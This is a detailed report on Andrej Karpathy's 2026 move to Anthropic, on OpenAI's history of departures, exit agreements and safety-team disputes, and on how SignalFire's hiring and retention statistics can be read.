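# Karpathy's move to Anthropic and the flow of researchers from OpenAI

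## Karpathy's move and the claim of a pattern

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 19 May 2026 he announced that he had joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees and the maker of the Claude models. The financial news site Benzinga called him the third high-profile OpenAI figure to make this change "in under two years" and said no comparable Anthropic researcher had gone to OpenAI. Much of the other coverage also treated the hire as another case of OpenAI losing people to Anthropic.

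Karpathy announced the move in a four-sentence post on X, which the Indian business newspaper Mint reprinted in full. He wrote that he had joined Anthropic, that he thought the next few years at the frontier of large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) would be "especially formative", that he was excited to "get back to R&D", and that he planned to resume his work in education "in time". Anthropic confirmed that he was starting that week on its pre-training team, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*. Durán's *OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* adds that he reports to Nick Joseph, the head of pre-training.

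In a welcome post quoted in TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic*, Joseph wrote that Karpathy would build a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. Karpathy had tried something similar on his own in March. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’* that he ran a coding agent unattended on a small model for two days, and that in 700 experiments the agent found 20 improvements that cut a larger model's training time by 11%.

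Joseph also used to work at OpenAI, where he worked on models that write code and, according to TechRadar, was on the safety team. In a May 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host introduced him as one of the small group who left OpenAI with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who went on to found Anthropic. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, now reports to Joseph, who left OpenAI in 2020 while Karpathy was working at Tesla.

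### The two companies and the work they compete over

OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit. Its launch post, OpenAI (2015), described research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and listed funders who had together committed $1 billion, among them Elon Musk and Sam Altman, now its chief executive. It has since turned into a very large commercial business. Anthropic came out of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI in 2020 with his sister and nine other employees, by the account in Mint's *'Why argue with someone you don't trust?'*

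OpenAI and Anthropic are both frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models. According to Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have…*, they compete for talent, customers, funding and technological leadership. They were close on funding and sales when Karpathy moved. Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion and reported talks that could value Anthropic at $900 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion in April, against a reported $24 billion for OpenAI in March, though OpenAI's figure leaves out sales through cloud partners, so the two are not directly comparable. There is also personal ill feeling. Altman complained on a podcast in April about the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI, and Amodei told Bloomberg in June that there was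 no point in arguing with someone whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust.

Labs build a model in stages, and researchers usually specialise. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Joseph told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that pre-training had historically used perhaps 99% of the computing power in many cases. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape the model's behaviour and its skills at tasks such as coding or mathematics. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and much of it takes place within post-training.

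Joseph also gave a reason why a lab would care so much about individual hires. When asked what held back better models, he said that Anthropic had a lot of computing power and data, and that people and time were probably the main limits. In his account, improved algorithms come from people. He was speaking two years before Karpathy's arrival, and as the manager of a team of more than 40, but his answer fairly explains why one researcher's change of job makes news.

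### Two periods at OpenAI

Karpathy's website says he was a research scientist and founding member at OpenAI from 2015 to 2017. OpenAI's launch post also lists him as one of seven "other founding members", alongside Ilya Sutskever as research director, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer, and Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Many outlets call all eleven co-founders. Rivals were recruiting from OpenAI well before Anthropic existed. In 2017 Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, hired Karpathy away to run AI at Tesla. Observer quotes an email from that year in which Musk expected "the OpenAI guys" to be furious.

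Karpathy left Tesla in 2022 and rejoined OpenAI in February 2023. He said he built a new team there working on midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and on synthetic data, which is training material that models generate. He left on Monday 12 February 2024 and confirmed it in a post the next day, saying that "nothing 'happened'" and that his exit did not follow from "any particular event, issue or drama" (Gizmodo, 2024). In the longer text of the post in Storyboard18, he also called the team really strong and the company's plans very exciting, and said he would work on personal projects.

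Gizmodo was skeptical of this. It wrote that something was obviously going on among OpenAI's researchers, and pointed to the board's firing of Altman three months earlier, Altman's return, and Sutskever's unclear position. All of this was true and may have influenced Karpathy, but Gizmodo made the connection itself, and Karpathy's post contains no complaint about OpenAI.

Later in 2024 he started Eureka Labs, an education company that meant to combine good teaching material with AI tutors. Several reports from 2026 run the two events together. Roytburg has him leaving OpenAI in order to start Eureka Labs, and so does The Next Web's *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic to supercharge Claude’s pre-training with AI*, whereas in February 2024 he had mentioned only personal projects. The Next Web adds that Eureka Labs' work is now on hold. (It also dates his Anthropic announcement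 to a Monday, a day early.)

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026) makes a more consequential error by saying he left OpenAI for the second time "last year", in 2025. Gizmodo's report from the week he left and the dates on his website both rule this out. He joined Anthropic 27 months after leaving OpenAI, and the error would shorten that gap by at least most of a year.

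Karpathy's move was indirect, because he ran his own venture between leaving OpenAI and joining Anthropic. When a researcher moves directly from one lab to the other, leaving and joining are more or less a single decision. Karpathy made the two decisions more than two years apart, so his exit in 2024 is weak evidence of any preference for Anthropic. Any inside knowledge he had of OpenAI's methods was also more than two years old when he arrived.

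### His reasons, and other people's

Karpathy said in May 2026 that he made the move because he expected the period ahead to be formative and wanted to return to research. Those reasons explain why he went back to a frontier lab, but he has not said publicly why he chose Anthropic over OpenAI.

Two months earlier, Sarah Guo, the host of the podcast No Priors, had asked Karpathy in an interview why he was not doing his automated research inside a frontier lab, with colleagues and far more computing power. He called it a loaded question and argued both sides. Fortune (2026) dates the interview to Friday 20 March.

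His case for staying outside was mostly about independence. People at the labs have a large financial stake in a technology that, by their own account, will change humanity dramatically. He said OpenAI's founders had been trying to solve this very problem, and that it was still not fully resolved. Employees also feel pressure over what to say. He said nobody forces them, but there are things they cannot say and things the organisation would like them to say, and he felt "a bit more aligned with humanity" on the outside. He also doubted how much influence an employee would have once the stakes became really high, since employees can contribute ideas but are not in charge of the company.

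Karpathy's argument for joining a lab was that the labs are opaque and are working on what comes next, so an outsider's judgement will "start to drift". He said this made him nervous. He preferred to alternate, spending some time in a lab, doing good work there, and coming out again. "Maybe in the future I'll want to join again," he said, and Guo joked that Karpathy was looking for a job.

Karpathy's May announcement is consistent with the plan from March. His wish to "get back to R&D" fits his worry about drifting, and his promise to resume teaching "in time" fits the idea of a limited stay. But he has not connected the two, and he has announced no end date. Nor did he resolve his earlier objections, which applied to frontier labs in general, including Anthropic. He had also said that he wished there were more labs and disliked seeing decisions left to two or three people behind closed doors.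 The closest he came to a preference between companies was a remark about products, which is weak evidence of why he chose Anthropic. He praised the personality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which he said felt like a teammate, and found some competing tools dry.

Commentators were quicker to explain the move. Roytburg's headline uses the word "defect", which implies that Karpathy still owed OpenAI some allegiance, and the article concludes that he had decided to put his stake in the AI race. The Decoder's *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI* calls the choice a seemingly clear loss for OpenAI, but offers no evidence that OpenAI had tried to get him back. TechRadar suggested that the move was a vote of confidence in Anthropic ahead of its expected stock market listing. Buntz (2026), in *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software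 3.0 proponent Karpathy*, tied the hire to Anthropic's purchase of a developer-tools company, announced the day before, but acknowledged that Anthropic had said little about Karpathy beyond his role. Roytburg also suggested that the new job continues Karpathy's March experiment. This explanation has the best support, because Joseph described the job in almost the same terms, but it explains why Anthropic wanted Karpathy better than it explains why he chose to join.

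Karpathy's move poorly fits the familiar explanation that researchers join Anthropic because they worry about safety elsewhere. Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as the main beneficiary of such worries when Jan Leike, who had co-led an alignment team at OpenAI, moved there in May 2024. Karpathy did not mention safety when he left OpenAI or when he joined Anthropic, and his new work is on making models more capable. Grouping him with Leike therefore assumes a motive he did not give.

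### Third by which count?

Benzinga's "third" counts Karpathy's arrival at Anthropic in May 2026 after those of Leike in May 2024 and John Schulman, another founding member of OpenAI, in August 2024. The period is "under two years" by little more than a week, since Leike announced his move in late May 2024. Karpathy had left OpenAI before the period began.

Karpathy can also be counted as the third senior OpenAI researcher to join Anthropic in 2026, after Andrea Vallone and Max Schwarzer. This is a different count from Benzinga's, and only Karpathy appears in both. He is third again if only founding members count. Durk Kingma, who is also named in the launch post, joined Anthropic in October 2024 after several years at Google.

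| Rule for counting | Who qualifies | Karpathy's place |
|---|---|---|
| Benzinga's high-profile figures, May 2024 to May 2026 | Leike, Schulman, Karpathy | Third |
| Senior arrivals in calendar 2026 | Vallone, Schwarzer, Karpathy | Third |
| Founding members of OpenAI | Schulman, Kingma, Karpathy | Third |
| Everyone named above, May 2024 to May 2026 | Leike, Schulman, Kingma, Vallone, Schwarzer, Karpathy | Sixth |
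| Benzinga's list, direct moves only | Leike, Schulman | Not on the list |
| Benzinga's list, those still at Anthropic in May 2026 | Leike, Karpathy | Second |

Most of the variation comes from the word "high-profile", which can refer to fame, rank or being a founding member. Karpathy has a huge public following from his teaching videos, but he was not running a large part of OpenAI when he left. Vallone and Schwarzer were much less well known publicly but came from senior research jobs. Benzinga's list leaves both of them out, so it is too short if "high-profile" refers to rank. The omission makes more sense if the word refers to fame, but then the count is a poor measure of how much working capacity OpenAI lost.

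Indirect moves raise a separate difficulty, because whether to count them depends on the question. They are relevant to where experienced people choose to work, since Karpathy could presumably have chosen among many employers in 2026 and took Anthropic. They are less relevant to whether Anthropic is draining OpenAI's current staff. Karpathy had left OpenAI in early 2024, so his move in May 2026 did not reduce its workforce.

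Schulman's case shows why it matters whether people stay. He soon left Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that he was joining the start-up of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. He belongs in a tally of arrivals, but a tally of what Anthropic has gained should leave him out or at least mark him as gone. Observer mentions his exit, while Durán lists him in a "run of senior appointments" without mentioning it, so Durán's readers would reasonably suppose that he was still there.

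The other half of Benzinga's claim, that nobody comparable had gone from Anthropic to OpenAI, depends on what counts as comparable. Early in 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, as its head of preparedness, in charge of preparing for severe risks from its models. In The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman calls him "by far the best candidate" for the post. Scandinaro is far less famous than Karpathy, so Benzinga's claim holds if the measure is fame, but he is a clear counterexample if it is the importance of the job he took. The same standard should apply in both directions, and if it is loose enough to include Vallone and Schwarzer, it would be hard to justify excluding Scandinaro.

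The Next Web reported Karpathy's hire alongside OpenAI's loss of more than a dozen senior executives and researchers in two years, three of them on a single day in April 2026. That count includes Murati, who left to found her own company rather than join Anthropic. Anthropic was also hiring from elsewhere. Earlier in May it had hired Ross Nordeen, a founding member of Musk's AI company xAI, so some of the apparent flow from OpenAI may just reflect a fast-growing lab recruiting widely.

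## From Anthropic's founding to the departures of 2024

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. OpenAI (2020) credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT, and setting its research direction together with Ilya Sutskever. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project, and had told OpenAI it would "probably focus less on product development and more on research".

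The project became Anthropic. Daniela Amodei had worked on recruiting and engineering management at OpenAI and had led its language-model project with Alec Radford, whose work started the GPT series. Jack Clark, another founder, had been OpenAI's policy director. Anthropic began with people who had just helped build GPT-3, which OpenAI described as the most powerful language model to date.

The farewells were friendly. Altman said he looked forward to collaborating "for years to come". Amodei told colleagues that everyone involved shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person at most kinds of work). Neither man mentioned a dispute, although later accounts describe a long one.

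### Safety, power and trust

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, in which he included OpenAI, expected to improve the world by building and selling useful products. A public-good company would do safety research and address the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo is the closest thing to a statement from the time of his reasons for leaving, and it agrees with OpenAI's remark about less product and more research. His more recent explanation, that he did not trust Altman or share his vision, is much more personal.

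Keach Hagey and Berber Jin described the memo in a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which To Vima republished. They spoke to current and former employees of both companies and to people close to the leaders. In their account, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety concerns, but also after years of fighting over power and credit, much of it between Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president.

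Some early quarrels were about principle. In 2017 Brockman proposed that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China came close to treason, and he considered quitting. Other quarrels were about management. That same year, Musk asked for a list of employees and their contributions, and OpenAI then dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 employees, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei found this needlessly cruel.

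After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman accepted. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him if he did a bad job. When work on GPT began, Amodei and his sister Daniela refused to let Brockman take part, and Daniela offered to step down from the project rather than have him on it. In 2020 Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela called in the executive, who knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said it.

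Altman tried to keep Dario Amodei, who replied that he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Both conditions concern authority rather than any particular safety measure. The safety explanation could still be true, because someone who distrusts a company's handling of a dangerous technology may well want a way around its chief executive, so the two motives are hard to separate. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to emphasise safety, since it presents itself to customers as the safer lab, and people at OpenAI have an equally obvious reason to emphasise the desire for authority.

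A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026, gives Amodei's account more support. According to Tech Brew, it draws on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI. The summary *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* describes one dispute over the company's charter. Amodei had helped draft a clause obliging OpenAI to give its resources to any competitor closer to building safe AGI. During the 2019 deal with Microsoft, he found a provision that let Microsoft block mergers, which would have made the clause nearly worthless. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud to him, though Altman says he does not remember this. If the notes are accurate, the argument was about both a safety commitment and honesty. They are one participant's record, but Amodei made them before OpenAI and Anthropic were competitors.

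Sutskever, who stayed in 2020, later came to a similar view of Altman. In October 2025, he confirmed in testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written to the company's independent directors in 2023 about Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" and setting executives against each other. He conceded that some of his claims came second-hand from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had not checked them. His evidence mostly concerns a later period, so it supports the Amodeis' opinion of Altman more than it supports their account of 2020.

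### Superalignment and the promise of 20%

OpenAI continued its own safety research after the split. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The team aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" (quoted in Shapira, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*). OpenAI said it had no solution yet for steering such a system, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work.

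Compute means computing power, in practice time on specialised chips. Alignment researchers need it for experiments on large models, and they compete for it with the teams that train and run the company's products. A public promise of a fixed share was therefore a strong signal and would have given the team some protection.

The wording, however, specified the amount but not the timing. "To date" meant a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding anything it bought later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said the researchers never learned how the company would calculate the share. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

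That last reading gives OpenAI only a weak defence. Under it, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team in May 2024, after only ten months, because most of the computing power was not yet due. But dissolving the team left nobody to receive the rest, and Kahn's half-dozen sources all said that the team had never received anything close to 20%. They also said that senior managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The team did publish one notable result, in December 2023, when it got a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, as a small-scale stand-in for people supervising a machine cleverer than they are. One source said that the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

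The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote and then took him back. Sutskever stepped down from the board and never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortages went back to the start. If the five are right, the team suffered partly because of the fight over Altman, but the other account would mean that OpenAI gave the team too little even while its chief scientist was running it, which reflects worse on the original promise.

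During the same crisis, the two companies discussed a merger that could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea, Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

### Leike goes to Anthropic

According to OODA Loop, Leike had come to OpenAI from DeepMind and had worked on ChatGPT, its predecessor InstructGPT, and GPT-4. He and Sutskever both resigned in mid-May 2024. On 17 May, Leike explained his decision in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and at times "struggling for compute". In his most quoted line, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat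 to shiny products".

In the closing post, which Goldman (2024) reproduced, he told OpenAI's employees that they could still change the culture and that he was counting on them, and he did not ask them to follow him out.

OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and agreed that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They described a different approach, with much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about how to control future ones. This is a real technical disagreement, since researchers can test an existing model directly but can only guess how a later one will behave. But their reply addressed only the choice of research and did not answer Leike's complaint about computing power.

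Leike announced on 28 May that he had joined Anthropic, less than two weeks after his posts about OpenAI. He said he would continue the Superalignment mission there with a new team. The team would work on scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to check AI output that is too difficult for them to judge unaided. It would also study how a weaker supervisor can get good behaviour from a stronger model, the question behind the December 2023 experiment, and try to automate alignment research. Of all the moves in 2024, his fits the safety explanation best, because he went directly to Anthropic, stated his complaint before announcing the new job, and continued the same research there.

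### The exit agreements

Few people had criticised OpenAI so publicly on leaving. On the day of Leike's posts, Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed one likely reason. OpenAI had been giving departing employees an agreement that imposed a lifelong ban on criticising the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Willison quotes Piper's estimate that this was likely worth millions of dollars per person.

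Most departing employees signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, refused, and Piper's reporting followed. According to Business Insider, Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Altman responded the next day in a post, which Pixel Envy reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any of its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

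Four days later Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 that contained such provisions. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* also names Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, among the executives who had reportedly signed such papers. Some leavers had been given only a week to decide. Altman may not have read or remembered the provisions, but his signature weakens his claim of ignorance. In a court declaration in April 2025, Todor Markov, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov was by then working for a competitor, though he also had first-hand experience of OpenAI.

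OpenAI withdrew the terms on Thursday 23 May. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that the company was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now. OpenAI would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it, except where the clause was mutual. That exception may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

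The message also said that OpenAI would not enforce non-solicitation terms, which typically stop a leaver from recruiting former colleagues. The newspapers gave this little attention, but it meant that former OpenAI employees at Anthropic had one less legal reason to avoid approaching their old teams.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, in a milder form. A co-founder acknowledged in 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. He also said some earlier agreements were unclear about whether people could mention the terms. A former employee disputed this, saying his own agreement had explicitly forbidden it.

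Someone who left OpenAI before 23 May 2024 without criticizing it may have had no complaints, or may have had a great deal of money at stake. This makes Karpathy's February 2024 post, in which he said that nothing had happened, a weaker sign that he left contented, although there is no evidence that an exit agreement influenced it.

### Schulman's short stay

John Schulman left in August 2024, after OpenAI had dropped these terms, and his account of the company was nearly the opposite of Leike's. He had worked on post-training, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that he also oversaw OpenAI's safety efforts as head of alignment science, so he was in a good position to judge how the company treated safety work.

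Schulman's note to colleagues, which the discussion thread *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* reproduces, said he wanted to concentrate more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He expected to gain new perspectives at Anthropic and to work with people deeply engaged in the subjects that interested him most. He wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI" and that the company's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

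Schulman and Leike could both have been sincere. Leike was describing one team's struggle for chips up to May, while Schulman was describing the attitude of OpenAI's leaders as he saw it in August. Schulman also had reasons to be polite to a company he had helped start. Still, his explanation is the only direct evidence of his motives, and it describes a choice between two kinds of job. Despite this, three weeks later *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) listed him among the safety researchers who had left. The article's main source said that people were "individually giving up" on the company.

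In February 2025, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* that Schulman had left Anthropic "just five months after signing on", though it was closer to six counting from his August announcement. Goldman found his reasons unclear. In a short statement, Schulman said that leaving had not been easy, that he had enjoyed the research environment and his colleagues, and that he had found another opportunity "extremely compelling". He thanked Leike and Dario Amodei, among others. He had been just as complimentary about OpenAI six months before, so his praise is weak evidence about either company.

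Schulman's choice of employer is more informative. Murati's company, Thinking Machines, was a new venture with no announced product, and some of its staff later went to OpenAI. According to Kahn's sources, Murati was also among the executives who took part in the decisions to refuse Superalignment's requests for chips. She did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Someone who had left OpenAI in protest at its treatment of safety research would probably have hesitated to work for her, so Schulman's move to Thinking Machines makes his account of why he left OpenAI more believable.

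Schulman left Anthropic about 15 months before Karpathy arrived, so the company never employed all three men on Benzinga's list at the same time.

### The safety staff and Kingma

Leike and Schulman were the best known of a larger group who left. Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the long-term safety of AGI, and about 16 remained. Goldman names Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Markov among those who left. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated. He suspected that the others shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and was not ready for it, but he could not speak for all of them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

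These figures come from a single former employee with strong views about the company. They leave out OpenAI's other safety staff, who worked on its current models. Kokotajlo himself said that some former Superalignment researchers had found similar work on other teams. Most importantly for the comparison with Anthropic, the figures measure OpenAI's losses, not where people went. Sutskever, for example, founded his own company. Markov did go to Anthropic, but his court declaration shows only that he was there by April 2025, not whether he moved there directly.

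Durk Kingma joined Anthropic in October 2024, but he did not come directly from OpenAI. He had left OpenAI for Google in 2018, as Silicon Republic's *Yet another OpenAI co-founder joins Anthropic, this time Durk Kingma* reports. Kingma is a machine-learning researcher known for the Adam optimizer, a widely used method of adjusting a model during training, which Maginative lists among his main contributions.

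He gave a reason related to safety, at least in general terms, and did not complain about OpenAI. He wrote that Anthropic's approach "resonates significantly with my own beliefs" and that he wanted to help it develop powerful AI responsibly. Capacity's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI co-founder Durk Kingma* (2024) quotes the longer version of the post, in which he also looked forward to joining former colleagues from both OpenAI and Google.

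Anthropic hired him from Google, but several outlets reported his move as a new departure from OpenAI. Quinn wrote in *Another OpenAI Co-founder Joins Anthropic Amid Exec Exodus* that the co-founder would leave OpenAI for its rival, and connected the move with Murati's resignation a few days earlier.

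## 2025: the first measurements of the flow, and rising pay

Until 2025, the evidence that OpenAI was losing people to Anthropic consisted of individual names, plus Kokotajlo's estimate of how many safety researchers had left OpenAI for any destination. The first widely quoted measurement came on 20 May 2025, in the venture capital firm SignalFire's yearly report on technology hiring. SignalFire (2025) put the flow of engineers between OpenAI and Anthropic at 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favour, and the flow between Google DeepMind and Anthropic at nearly 11 to 1. It also reported retention rates, the share of hires still at a company after a stated time, of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

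The figures come from Beacon, SignalFire's database, which tracks more than 650 million people. The retention rates rely on public LinkedIn profiles, and SignalFire warned that some contain errors or incomplete dates. Researchers who change labs may also be slow to announce it. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, noted that two engineers had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta that summer and that neither had updated their public profiles by August. Figures based on LinkedIn would still have counted them as Anthropic employees.

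### Retention over two years

SignalFire measured the share of people who had joined a lab at least two years earlier and were still there at the end of their second year. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, instead described the 80% as a rate "for employees hired over the last two years". Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, used the same description. A lab could reach 80% much more easily with this group, because its members have not yet had two full years in which to leave, and at a fast-growing company many of them started only months ago. Jackson's description, which refers to people hired between 2021 and early 2023, is close to what SignalFire measured.

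Under the correct definition, the 80% covers people who joined Anthropic in roughly its first two years and excludes everyone hired in 2024. Schulman joined in August 2024 and left within six months, so his departure did not lower Anthropic's rate. Karpathy's second period at OpenAI, from February 2023 to February 2024, falls inside the window, so his departure lowered OpenAI's rate if SignalFire had his dates right.

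Anthropic lost 20 of every 100 hires within two years, and OpenAI lost 33. The difference is substantial and fits what is known about OpenAI's troubles in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind is too small to mean much, especially since SignalFire published no headcounts or margins of error. The rates cover all employees, not only researchers, and do not separate resignations from dismissals or show where people went next. SignalFire gave Meta's retention rate as 64%, but that covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI lab separately.

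### What 8 to 1 can mean

SignalFire wrote that engineers were "8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse". Burleigh left out "than the reverse", so her readers had to guess the comparison. Even the full sentence can mean two quite different things.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500, and that in one year 40 engineers move from OpenAI to Anthropic and 5 move the other way. By count, the flow is 8 to 1. But that is 2% of OpenAI's engineers and 1% of Anthropic's, so an OpenAI engineer is only twice as likely to switch. The count shows which company gained people from the other, but the rate per head is a better measure of whose employees were more inclined to switch.

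If the 8 to 1 ratio were per head, the flow to Anthropic would have to be far larger. In the same invented companies, if 1% of Anthropic's engineers again left for OpenAI, 8% of OpenAI's engineers would have to go to Anthropic. That is 160 people against 5, or 32 to 1 by count, and those 160 would increase Anthropic's engineering staff by almost a third.

SignalFire published neither its formula nor the number of moves, so it is unclear whether its ratios compare counts of moves or rates per head. The phrase "more likely" suggests a rate per head. However, SignalFire also called the DeepMind ratio partly expected, because DeepMind's "larger, tenured team is ripe for movement". The team's size would help explain a count, but a rate per head already adjusts for size. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer ranked the companies from which Anthropic hires most: Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft,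 Amazon and Databricks. OpenAI was not on the list, which would be surprising if its engineers were leaving for Anthropic on the scale that a rate of 8 to 1 per head implies.

The figure is therefore probably a count, in which case about eight engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. OpenAI was the larger company, so the difference in how willing individual engineers were to switch would have been smaller than 8 to 1, perhaps much smaller.

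Without the missing numbers, readers can't tell whether a ratio of 8 to 1 describes 80 people and 10, or 8 people and 1. In the smaller case, one more engineer going to OpenAI would have cut the ratio to 4 to 1. SignalFire also didn't adjust for how many jobs each company had to offer, and a lab that is expanding quickly will draw more people from almost everywhere.

The May report does not define "engineer", so it is also unclear whether the ratio includes the researchers who made the news. A later SignalFire report counts people with titles such as software engineer or machine-learning engineer and leaves out ambiguous titles. If SignalFire used the same rule in May, the data may not include research scientists such as Leike.

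The ratio doesn't reliably measure discontent, because it can be high simply when very few people move in the other direction. DeepMind's ratio was higher than OpenAI's, even though DeepMind kept nearly as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did and reportedly bound some researchers with non-compete clauses.

### Engineers hired against engineers lost

SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (7 August 2025) uses a different measure, comparing how many engineers a company hired with how many left, whatever their previous or next employer. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each hired between two and three engineers for every one who left. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* gives the exact ratios.

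| Company | Still there after two years (May 2025) | Engineers hired for each one lost (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |
| Google | 78% (DeepMind only) | 1.17 |

Anthropic's ratio of engineers hired to engineers lost was about 23% higher than OpenAI's, a much smaller gap than one might expect from the 8-to-1 figure. OpenAI was losing engineers to Anthropic, but it was hiring more than two for every one it lost overall, so it was not running short of them. It may, however, have been losing people who were hard to replace.

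This ratio can hide a high rate of departure when a company is hiring rapidly. A company of 1,000 engineers that loses 100 and hires 268 has the same ratio as one that loses 25 and hires 67. SignalFire cautioned that established companies such as Meta and Google could not be expected to grow as fast as the young labs. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) added that Anthropic's and OpenAI's small headcounts and short histories made retention difficult to assess.

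SignalFire partly agreed, leaving the newer AI labs out of its August figures on long-term retention because they did not yet have enough history. Those figures followed engineers for three or four years. In May it had advertised Anthropic's "80% retention dominance", which was measured over two years. The two reports are compatible because they cover different periods, but SignalFire sounded much more confident in the May headline than in the August method note.

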